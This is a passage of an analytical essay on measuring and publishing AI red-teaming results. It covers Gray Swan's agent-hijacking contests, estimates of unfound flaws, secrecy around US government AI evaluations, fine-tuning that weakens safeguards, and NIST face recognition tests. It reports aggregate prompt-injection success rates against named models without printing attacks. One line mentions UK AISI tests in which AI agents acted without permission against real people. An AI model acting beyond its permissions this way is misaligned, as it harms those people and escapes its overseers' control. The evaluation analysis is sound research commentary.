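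The pooled rate is the share of all attempts in the contest that succeeded. An organiser can use it to estimate how many successes to expect from another contest with the same mix of people and effort. The average per person measures how often an attempt succeeds for the average participant. It is the better guide to what would happen if Tenbury's customers each tried to mislead the chatbot, provided that they resembled the participants.

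To judge whether one determined person could break the chatbot, Tenbury needs to know how often someone succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts, which neither rate measures. The expert would be almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts, while a novice making ten would have about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

A separate Gray Swan benchmark measured how repeated attempts affected the success of strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the figures for ten and 100 attempts would be 38 and 99 per cent. The observed figure for 100 attempts is much lower, which suggests that some tasks were far harder than others,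 so an attacker who had already failed many times was probably facing a hard one.

The model's figure was 4.7 per cent on the benchmark, more than nine times its 0.5 per cent in the contest. The tests differed in several ways, but part of the gap probably arises because the contest counted everyone's failed experiments.

### What the prizes reward

The 2025 contest gave prizes for the most successes, for speed and for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario. Gray Swan paid 161 people. The top ten received about $53,700, or 31 per cent of the money, and the person in fourth place earned the most because they won prizes in other categories.

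The five leaders tied on 924 unique successes and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken every combination of model and scenario that counted for 21 of the 22 models. Breaking the same combination again earned a tester nothing on that leaderboard, so testers had to move on to harder ones. The numbers of attempts fit this explanation. Testers made 118,905 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the hardest models to break, and 57,382 on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the easiest.

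Such a rule can change which product looks safer. Suppose Tenbury's chatbot reveals another tenant's address in 20 per cent of attempts and bank details in 2 per cent, while a rival reveals each in 5 per cent. If testers divide their attempts equally between the two tasks, Tenbury's overall rate is 11 per cent and the rival's is 5 per cent. But suppose a contest pays only for a tester's first success on each task. With Tenbury's chatbot, a tester needs an average of five attempts to get an address and 50 to get bank details, so the overall rate is two successes in 55 attempts, or 3.6 per cent. With the rival, a tester needs an average of 20 attempts for each task, so the rate is still 5 per cent. Tenbury's chatbot then looks safer because testers make most of their attempts on bank details, which it rarely reveals.

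Prizes for speed may also discourage careful work. In a blog post about an earlier contest, *Gray Swan AI*, one contestant recalls that when each "first break" earned a prize, everyone raced to break as many models as they could. The small awards for single examples at DEF CON in 2024 had a similar effect.

Organisers can pay for other kinds of findings. In 2025, Gray Swan also gave prizes for reporting refusals of harmless requests, and to beginners for their first success. The top ten participants won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, which probably attracted people who wanted a career in the field, in addition to those drawn by the money.

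A larger prize fund may attract more participants. One contest had four times the prize fund of the other and about four times as many participants, which works out to about $86 per participant in each. This could be a coincidence, since there were only two contests and they also differed in length and publicity.

### Hidden names

Gray Swan hid the models' names in both contests, as NIST does with applications in ARIA. In 2025 each model apparently had one code name, such as Polaris or Vega, so contestants could have told each other which was easiest. In the later contest, every participant saw a different set of code names in alphabetical order. The platform selected the first name by default, so each person's starting model was in effect random.

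Shuffling the names can spread people's first attempts evenly, but testers can still find out how hard a model is to break. They saw each agent's response immediately and could switch models whenever they liked. Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, received fewer attempts than most, the reverse of the pattern in 2025. It received about 12,000, compared with about 19,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and an average of about 20,900 for all 13 models. Testers may have given up on it when they could succeed faster against other models.

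When a model enters a contest can also affect its results. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 near the end of the 2025 contest, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then, testers had spent weeks learning what worked on the other models. Attacks on o3 succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, but testers made only 13,958 attempts.

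### How far the ranking reflects the models

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences in success rates reflect the models rather than the attention each received. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and those with more attackers did not have systematically higher rates. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and the ranking of the models stayed largely stable during the contest.

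The number of attackers is a weak measure of how hard a model was tested when one person may make 5,000 attempts and another five. Two models could each have 150 attackers, but only one might face a persistent expert. Suppose ordinary testers succeed in 1 per cent of their attempts against a model, and an expert who succeeds three times as often makes a sixth of all attempts. The overall attack success rate would then be 1.3 per cent. That effect would be large enough to produce the whole gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.3 per cent, but not the 17-fold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

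The strongest evidence for the ranking comes from a rerun after the contest. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, leaving out some for models that cannot process images. This largely removed differences in effort. Opus 4.5 was again the hardest to break, with 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest by a wide margin in the contest, but in the rerun attacks succeeded less often against it (45 per cent) than against Qwen3 VL 235B (53 per cent) or Nova 1 Premier (51 per cent).

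The rerun is also biased, because it used attacks that had worked in the contest. Of these, 344 had worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus 4.5. Gemini didn't come last in the rerun despite this bias against it, so its last place in the contest is doubtful, though it clearly belongs among the weaker models.

The models also did not all face the same test. Three could not process images, so their results exclude the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen. The attack success rate against Gemini in those scenarios was 16.2 per cent. Gemini would still have had the highest rate without them, but by a smaller margin. Gray Swan also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most models but left it on in three, including Gemini. Kimi K2 resisted the rerun attacks slightly better with reasoning on, so this setting may have affected the ranking.

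CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt. The evidence supports this for large differences. A company choosing between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had good reason to consider Opus more secure against this type of attack, but not to expect exactly one hijacking in every 200 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues warn that, because effort was uneven, the absolute rates do not measure security in real use.

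### Later rounds and newer entrants

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists later contests of the same kind in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan reported that in a different contest in November 2026, covering 24 models, success rates ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The range of developers has also changed. The 2025 contest included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. The contest published in 2026 had none from Cohere or Mistral but added models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those models were open-weight, so the organisers could have included them without the developers' agreement.

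Reflection AI is a clearer case of a newer developer volunteering. It entered Beam, the first open-weight model it has released, in a contest that began in October 2026, and it helped to fund the prizes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the prize fund is $300,000 and that the other sponsors are Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

The rates from successive rounds don't by themselves show whether models became safer or less safe, because the scenarios, models and testers all changed. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that developers had made their models substantially more robust. He also said that fewer people were now both able and willing to test them, since attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If people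 like that lawyer stop taking part, success rates could fall even if the models stay the same.

New recruits can have a similar effect. Gray Swan has redesigned its platform to attract beginners, with easier challenges and training certificates. In the example of the expert and the 99 novices, suppose another 1,000 novices join and make ten attempts each. They add 10,000 attempts and about 100 successes, so the pooled rate falls from 5.5 to about 1.8 per cent, even though the expert can still break Tenbury's chatbot as easily as before. Organisers could reveal this kind of change by publishing a separate rate for people who had taken part in earlier rounds.

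### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Organisers can't tell from a success rate how many flaws remain. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, points out that successes kept arriving at a roughly constant rate. Many flaws may have been left, but testers can also keep up a steady rate by reusing one flaw. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with a few words changed counted as a new success. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, likewise warns that a larger number of successes may be one attack repeated.

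An organiser that has sorted its findings into distinct flaws can estimate the total from two groups that worked separately. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose one group of testers finds 40 flaws in Tenbury's chatbot and another finds 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. The first group found 12 of the second group's 30 flaws, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 40 are 40 per cent of the total, and the chatbot has about 100:

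estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unfound. The estimate is rough, because a few more or fewer shared flaws would change it a good deal. The 95 per cent range for the total is about 65 to 130 flaws, allowing only for chance.

The method assumes that a flaw found by one group is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second group. This assumption fails when testers have the same habits. Suppose both groups learned from the same online guide and looked in the same places, so 20 flaws appear on both lists instead of 12. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The groups have found 50 different flaws, fewer than before, but only ten seem to remain.

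Flaws that neither group would ever look for do not affect the estimate. If the chatbot has another 60 flaws that appear only in Bengali, and nobody in either group writes Bengali, the estimate is still 100. But the true total is 160, so 102 flaws remain unfound instead of 42.

The estimate can also be too high. If the organiser asks one group to test questions about eviction and the other to test privacy, the groups will find few of the same flaws, however thorough they are. With only four in common, the estimate would be 300. But in an open contest, shared habits are probably the more common problem. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have arrived at similar attacks because they knew the same techniques. About 15,000 people belong to the online chat community around Gray Swan's contests, according to Kahn, so ideas can spread easily.

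Using an automated tester as the second group may not solve the problem. Gray Swan's automated tester, Shade, learned partly from attacks that people had entered in the company's contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* adds that the version of Shade used for hijacking agents was trained against Claude models, and advises caution in comparing its results for different models. Shade's findings would probably overlap too much with those of Gray Swan's human testers.

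The ministry would do better to recruit its second group elsewhere. If it split its eighty volunteers into two teams, both would be mostly computer security students and would probably find many of the same flaws. A team of housing advisers who had never met the students would be more likely to find different ones. Even then, some flaws would be easy for everyone to find and others hard for everyone, so the ministry should treat the estimate as a minimum.

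## What is published and who decides

After the testing ends, someone decides how much to publish. The housing ministry could withhold its report, publish scores without saying which chatbot got which, or name the chatbots but leave out the transcripts that show how they failed. If it held a trial every year, it could publish only the years whose results it liked. Readers would find that last choice the hardest to notice, because every published figure can be accurate.

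### The missing CAMLIS report

The organisers of the 2024 red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS finished a report on it, but nobody published it. WIRED first reported this in August 2025. According to The Decoder, WIRED's sources, who had inside knowledge of the exercise, put this down to fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A blog post by one of the testers, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never came out and dates this to January 2025.

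If WIRED's sources are right, whoever held the report back was probably guessing what the next administration would dislike, not following its orders. One participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity. Another theory is that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. None of these explanations concerns the four companies' products, so the missing report is no sign that they did badly. The unpublished report could also have warned other organisations planning tests with NIST's guide about the parts that testers found too vague.

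### A framework without a public text

The US government has not published even the rules of its framework for testing AI models before release. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was complete but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Four days later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text and for records of its participants, their terms of participation and its legal authority. It sued the agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (Protect Democracy, 2026) states that new models were already going through the review.

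The text of the White House's AI testing framework was still unavailable on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government then released 132 pages of records. Officials had blacked out nearly everything except a few names, including that of the president's science adviser (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

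This secrecy makes it hard to settle even basic disagreements about the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, but the executive order behind the framework rules out any mandatory licence. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* gives some reason to doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice, since the government had already tried several times to restrict access to advanced models by other means. The newsletter also cites a WIRED report from 12 August that the White House planned to add open-weight models to the framework once they were capable enough, but companies that build such models can't look up what level of capability that means.

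### Results without names

The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON challenge released data that did not show which company's model was in each conversation. Judges ruled that the model had failed in about 15 per cent of conversations. If the eight models had equal shares of the conversations, each could have failed 15 per cent of the time, or one could have failed 50 per cent of the time and the other seven 10 per cent, since (50 + 7 × 10) ÷ 8 = 15. A company choosing a model would want to know which is true, but it can't find out from the released data.

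NIST's example scores from the ARIA pilot are anonymous too. If NIST had named the applications, a customer of the travel planner could have found its score, though the three applications still would not have been comparable. Even without names, a rival who knew the field could probably guess whose meal planner it was, because only five organisations entered and NIST described the planner's model as open-source with further training.

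### CAISI's published evaluations

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The centre would keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)).

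NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and NIST and UK AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. NIST also lists an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in mid-August. All three models are Chinese. This record could reflect a pause in publication that covered only American models, a general pause with exceptions, or a pause that officials soon lifted.

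The imbalance began before the reported instruction. The only evaluations on NIST's list devoted to American models come from the joint testing with Britain in late 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but outsiders have seen reports on only a handful. Confidentiality explains some of this, because American developers supply unreleased models in confidence, whereas CAISI owes no confidentiality to a company whose weights anyone can download. Even so, readers of the published reports will learn about many weaknesses in Chinese models and few in American ones, whatever the unpublished tests found.

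Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish. He argues in the letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026) that open findings help later researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe products. But his main example is CAISI's work on DeepSeek, so publishing only on Chinese models would partly satisfy his request.

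The Associated Press also reports, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

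UK AISI has published at least one report that reflects badly on its own work, about the tests in which AI agents acted without permission against real people and organisations. This is some evidence of openness, although people outside the institute were involved and might have revealed the incident anyway. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 systems. Pooling results from so many systems lets a government publish a trend without giving each product's score, but the trend doesn't help anyone choose between products.

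### An average of good results

Suppose the nine chatbots in the ministry's trial have failure rates of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 20 and 24 per cent, an average of 8 per cent. The ministry gives each company its own score, and the seven companies with the lowest rates print theirs in their brochures. A housing association that collects the brochures will calculate an average of 4 per cent, half the average for all nine, even though every printed score is accurate.

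If the association knows that nine companies entered, it can at least set limits on the average rate. The seven published rates add up to 28, and the two missing rates could each be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so the average for all nine lies between 3.1 and 25.3 per cent. If the ministry also publishes the average of 8 per cent, the association can calculate that all nine rates add up to 72. That leaves 44 for the two missing rates, an average of 22 per cent.

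An organiser can therefore undo much of the harm from selective advertising by publishing the number of entrants and their average score. This weakens anonymity somewhat, because if eight of the nine companies published their own scores, anyone could calculate the ninth's exactly.

### What developers can change

Developers often help write reports on their own models, as some did for the 2023 DEF CON challenge and for Dziemian and colleagues' 2026 paper on the Gray Swan contest. Their engineers can catch mistakes, such as a wrong setting, but can also argue for gentler wording, and readers see only the final text. The contest paper does not look heavily softened, since it names every model and reports successful attacks against all of them.

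Dziemian and colleagues shared their data on more restrictive terms. They published the test environment and 95 successful attacks, about 1 per cent of the total. All 95 worked on a Qwen model from Alibaba, and none worked on a closed model. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, while UK AISI and CAISI received the full set. Outsiders can rerun the test but can't check how the judges scored the other 99 per cent. Anyone who studied only the public attacks would also underestimate how easily an attack on one model works on another, because the researchers left out those that worked on closed models.

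Two agreements from late 2026 set out developers' rights more explicitly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

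Both arrangements give evaluators more freedom than a contract under which the developer must approve every report. How much more depends on details such as whether readers can see where text was cut. Readers can ask about a visible gap, but if the developer removes a paragraph and the evaluator closes up the text, they won't know that anything is missing. Delay can matter just as much, because a report that arrives three months late is little use to a hospital that has already signed a contract. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access may also tone down a report before the developer asks for any changes.

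### Reasons for secrecy

The best reason to withhold details is that a description of a working attack can help attackers until someone fixes the flaw. Another is that developers might train on the test questions if they see them. Details can also reveal trade secrets, which is a particular concern when a government tests a model that competitors don't know about.

Confidentiality can also bring in more developers. Suppose nine companies will enter the ministry's trial if it keeps their names confidential, but only four if it publishes them. If the ministry wants to find faults common to chatbots for tenants, it should prefer to test nine. A housing association choosing which product to buy would probably rather see four scores with names attached.

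These reasons support hiding an unrepaired flaw or the questions in the classified benchmark, but they hardly justify secrecy about the conditions of entry, which a developer needs to know before it can decide whether to apply.

Secrecy that makes sense to the participants also harms outsiders. According to Nolan, critics warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Representative Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned". Companies further down the supply chain have a more practical problem. If testers find a flaw in the model Tenbury rents and tell only the firm that built it, Tenbury's chatbot may have the flaw for months without anyone at Tenbury knowing.

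### What an organiser can safely disclose

Most of the information readers need to judge how participants were selected is neither secret nor dangerous. The ministry could publish figures like the following invented examples without naming a company or describing an attack.

| Item | The ministry's figures | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots on sale, eligible and entered | 60, 40 and 9 | Shows that 51 products remain untested |
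| Entrants that withdrew | None | Rules out early exits by weak products |
| Versions tested | 5 on sale, 4 unreleased | Shows that four scores describe products no tenant uses yet |
| Testers who signed up, and who made an attempt | 80 and 62 | Gives the real number of testers |
| Share of attempts by the ten busiest testers | 55% | Shows how much depends on a few people |
| Share of attempts in English | 97% | Warns against relying on the result for other languages |
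| Failure rates | 2% to 24%, average 8% | Exposes the weak products that an average hides |
| Cuts at developers' request | 3, all for security | Shows who influenced the text, and why |

CAISI could similarly state how many evaluations it completed each year, how many covered American models, and how many it published. Readers could then judge how selectively it publishes without learning anything about a particular model.

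Published details can identify a company when the group is small. If the ministry added that one entrant had fourteen employees and entered an unreleased version, any competitor would recognise Tenbury. The ministry could instead report company size in broad bands and merge any band with fewer than three companies into the next.

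## The case for including smaller developers and other sectors

If the housing ministry publishes its figures, readers will learn that fifty-one of the sixty chatbots for tenants went untested. Whether the ministry should pay to test more depends on what the tests are for. Some arguments for including more developers are about helping small firms and their users, while others are about the accuracy of the results. A programme that serves one aim may do little for the other.

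### Small firms' capacity to test

Kennedy and colleagues argue that most people who can run expert tests at scale work for the large AI laboratories, but that companies building on those laboratories' models share the duty to make AI safe. They conclude that public exercises should support small and medium-sized companies that might otherwise fail in that duty.

They give no figures on how much testing small companies do. Large developers' accounts fit the argument but don't prove it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on Microsoft's tests of more than 100 of its own products, an amount of testing no company of Tenbury's size could match. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) acknowledges that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to use outside red teams effectively at scale.

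Public funding is justified for testing products that could do serious harm, but hardly for every start-up's chatbot. A company that can't afford to test a product for people facing eviction perhaps shouldn't sell it, and free tests might encourage the company to do even less testing of its own. The strongest argument for funding the tests anyway is that tenants bear the harm and did not choose the supplier, so the public has an interest in finding the faults, whoever should have paid.

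A single event also doesn't help a company test its next version. OpenAI's paper recommends turning human testers' findings into repeatable evaluations. If the ministry's testers gave Tenbury 100 questions that had caused problems, along with the correct answers, its engineer could rerun them after every update.

### Safeguards after adaptation

Many companies adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. This can weaken the safeguards that the original developer trained into the model, so a good safety result for the original may not apply to the adapted version.

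Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe this loss of safety as a known effect of fine-tuning, even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. They think most well-intentioned developers probably don't realise it has happened. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Software that screens training data for toxic content can miss such examples. The problem can also affect companies that do no training themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may download a model someone else has fine-tuned and use it without repeating the original safety training.

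Suppose 200 companies each adapt a model that gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of test prompts. If 150 of the adapted versions stay at 2 per cent and 50 rise to 20 per cent, the average across the adapted versions is (150 × 2 + 50 × 20) ÷ 200 = 6.5 per cent. A government that tested only the original model would report 2 per cent.

It is unclear how large the loss is in real products. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that conclusions about the loss can change with the safety benchmark and the evaluator that scores the answers. Some fine-tuned models responded to safety prompts with incoherent text, which automatic evaluators did not score reliably. Fraser and colleagues also got surprisingly different results after trivial changes to the training set-up. The sample in *Safety Direction Adapter*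 leaned towards publicly documented models, so it can't show what share of adapted products have lost their safeguards. This uncertainty is a reason for a company to test the adapted version several times, with more than one benchmark, rather than rely on the original model's score.

Another objection is that developers can avoid the loss of safeguards. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) presents a training method, GuardSpace, that kept the safeguards of three models while improving their performance on new tasks. Requiring such a method might cost less than testing every product. However, the models were trained to judge the tone of film reviews, sort news stories and solve school mathematics problems, so a company that trained a model on medical records would still need to test whether the method had worked.

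The argument about fine-tuning doesn't apply to every small developer. Tenbury, for example, has not fine-tuned anything. Fine-tuning is more relevant to products like Changi General Hospital's colonoscopy summaries.

### Influence over standards

Organisers base testing standards on what they learn in trials. If only large firms take part, the standards may suit only companies with a large firm's staff and budget. If the ministry required two weeks of expert testing after any change to a chatbot, a company with a permanent red team could comply, but Tenbury, which updates its store of housing law every month, would spend nearly half the year in tests. It might then update less often and give tenants out-of-date advice.

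There is little evidence that this happens in AI testing. Large companies helped design the 2023 DEF CON challenge, and Microsoft offers its lessons as recommendations for others, but neither fact shows that the resulting rules are unsuitable for small firms. Large firms also have the most experience, so a standard they shaped could still be good.

Taking part in a test also doesn't give a company a say in the rules. Drawing on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, Singh and colleagues make a similar complaint that members of the public can usually evaluate only systems that companies have already built. A small firm might have more influence by commenting on a draft, as anyone can on NIST's guide to evaluating uplift. A test is still useful because it can expose problems that nobody would think to mention in a comment. For example, the ministry might not realise that its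 two-week rule was unworkable until Tenbury changed its database halfway through a test.

### Official tests and sales

If buyers prefer officially tested products, firms that can't get a test will lose sales however good their products are. Smaller developers worry that this will happen under the American pre-release framework. Buyers already have this preference in face recognition, which NIST has tested for decades. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, they often see a NIST evaluation as "table stakes", and some contracts require one. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that the French company Idemia is promoting its first place in most scenarios of one test.

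Buyers can also read too much into a result. In Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, the vendor TECH5 says customers use NIST's tests as a reference when choosing large identification systems for elections and passports. NIST notes that it tests the algorithms for creating and searching fingerprint records, not whole systems.

Taking part still brings a commercial advantage when entry is open, and the advantage may be larger, since a buyer who knows that any firm could have entered will be more suspicious of one that didn't. But open entry changes who can benefit. When an organiser invites five famous companies, a sixth with an equally good product loses out because it is less well known. In an open test, it can earn the same advantage with a good score, provided it can afford to take part.

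### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's tests are also the best evidence for the claim that a narrow group of developers can't represent a whole market. AFCEA, an American association for defence and security professionals, traces the tests to a counterdrug programme that evaluated prototypes the US government had paid for. NIST now has an "open door" for vendors worldwide.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka examined how accuracy varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. NIST described the developers as a majority of the industry. The report's list of developers has 106 numbered rows instead of 99, perhaps partly because some developers are listed twice. For example, Gemalto Cogent and its owner Thales have separate rows for algorithms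 with the same name.

The most important errors were false positives, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, which could let a stranger through a security gate. In an example from Grother and colleagues, an algorithm from Imperial College London compared different people of the same sex and country of birth. It wrongly matched 46 pairs in a million for Poland and 2,400 in a million for Vietnam, about fifty times as many. In general, false positives in one-to-one comparisons were most common for people from East Asia, East Africa and West Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans.

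Several algorithms from China didn't follow this pattern. Their false-positive rates for East Asian faces were low, sometimes lower than for white faces. An algorithm from the Japanese company Toshiba also had lower rates for people born in East Asia. These results showed that face recognition doesn't have to make more of these errors with East Asian faces. Officials might have concluded otherwise if only American companies had entered.

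The 2019 study didn't investigate why the Chinese algorithms were different. Training data with more East Asian faces is a plausible explanation, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause. The finding also depended on the range of photographs, not just on broad entry. Grother and colleagues had photographs of people from 24 countries, and they could not have seen the difference with photographs only from Europe.

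Although 99 developers took part, NIST's evaluation did not produce an average for the market. Developers could submit prototypes that nobody was selling, and Grother and colleagues refused to average results across algorithms. They compared doing so to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A buyer normally uses one algorithm and needs to know how that one performs.

A broad set of results also gives interested parties more to choose from. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, emphasises in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups, and uses this to question claims of inherent bias. Grother and colleagues found no detectable difference in false positives for some algorithms that search a database for a match, but they found differences in most of the algorithms they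 tested. The trade body is right that the bias isn't inherent, but travellers can still be affected by it if their local airport uses an algorithm that has these differences.

### The programme today

NIST renamed its face recognition tests in 2023, and the part that deals with identity is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. It runs continuously, and NIST allows one submission every four months in each main track. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that the limit stops developers from tuning their software to the test too quickly and saves computing power. Neurotechnology, a vendor, counts 451 developers in the table for one-to-one matching. That count can't be compared directly with the 99 developers in 2019, because the table may include developers that last submitted an algorithm years ago.

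The terms of entry prevent some of the selective reporting that occurs elsewhere. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which covers database searches, NIST publishes every result with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software, so it can't wait for its score before deciding whether to do so.

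Open entry has brought in strong developers that an organiser who invited only famous companies would probably have missed. Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics, image quality testing* reports that a start-up from Kazakhstan achieved the highest accuracy in four categories. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a "mystery American developer", rose to the top ranks for database searches in September 2026. Both are small firms that made headlines, so their results are weak evidence of how the typical small firm performs.

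Broad entry has not removed the unequal error rates, which persist in the latest one-to-one results (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

NIST now also requires new participants in its database test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). The rule should save computing time on algorithms that few people would buy, but it also means that the published results will cover a more accurate group than the one that wanted to enter. NIST could make that difference clear by publishing how many developers fell short.

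### Face matching and chatbots

The comparison with language models fails mainly because language models cost more to test. In face recognition, NIST usually knows from government records whether two photographs show the same person. Developers submit each algorithm as a fixed package that runs on NIST's computers and may not contact outside servers. For one part of the 2019 study, NIST's computers made 195 billion comparisons with each of 126 algorithms, and no person had to judge the answers.

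Tenbury couldn't send the ministry such a package, because its chatbot depends on a model that runs on another firm's servers. That firm might change the model during the test. Two correct answers about eviction can use different words, so a housing lawyer may have to judge them, and a tester can ask follow-up questions that no other product receives. Testing one more chatbot therefore takes the ministry many hours of skilled work, whereas NIST needs mostly computer time to test another face recognition algorithm. NIST's automated tests still take some upkeep. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reports that NIST closed them from July to September 2025 to update its computers and photographs.

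The entry rules are easier to transfer. The ministry could accept chatbots all year, limit how often each company may resubmit, and publish every score by name.

### The case for a narrow programme

The most serious argument against wider entry is that testing the most capable models should come first. One successful attack on a power grid could do more damage than thousands of wrong answers about rent, and only the most capable models are likely to give an attacker much help. Testing those models also benefits the companies that build on them. If 500 products use the model Tenbury rents, repairing one fault in that model may protect the users of all 500.

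This is a good reason for CAISI, with its small budget, not to test chatbots built for tenants, but a housing ministry could still test them with its own money. Testing the underlying model also can't reveal a mistake in Tenbury's store of housing law. A developer's size is a poor guide to the danger, because a small firm can download a powerful open-weight model and weaken its safeguards. The models that *Safety Direction Adapter* examined included some adapted for cyber security work and others deliberately trained to stop refusing requests.

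Expert testers are scarce as well. If Kennedy and colleagues are right that most of them work for AI laboratories, a government that tested hundreds of products would quickly run out of people. But different products need different experts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research showing that most in-house red teamers have limited knowledge of law, language and culture. A Bengali-speaking housing adviser has that knowledge but would be of little use in a test for cyber weapons, so the two kinds of test would compete for fewer people than it seems. *Reality Check* (2025) presents testing by the public as a way to complement experts and cover a wider range of risks. The ministry would still need qualified people to judge what the public found.

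Security adds to the cost. OpenAI's paper warns that red teaming, particularly of the most advanced systems, can produce information that helps people misuse them. Testers then need secure computers and strict rules about who sees the results, and each additional participant increases the risk of a leak. Tests of a chatbot that can only answer questions about tenancies don't need the same protection, though tests of an adapted model with strong hacking skills might.

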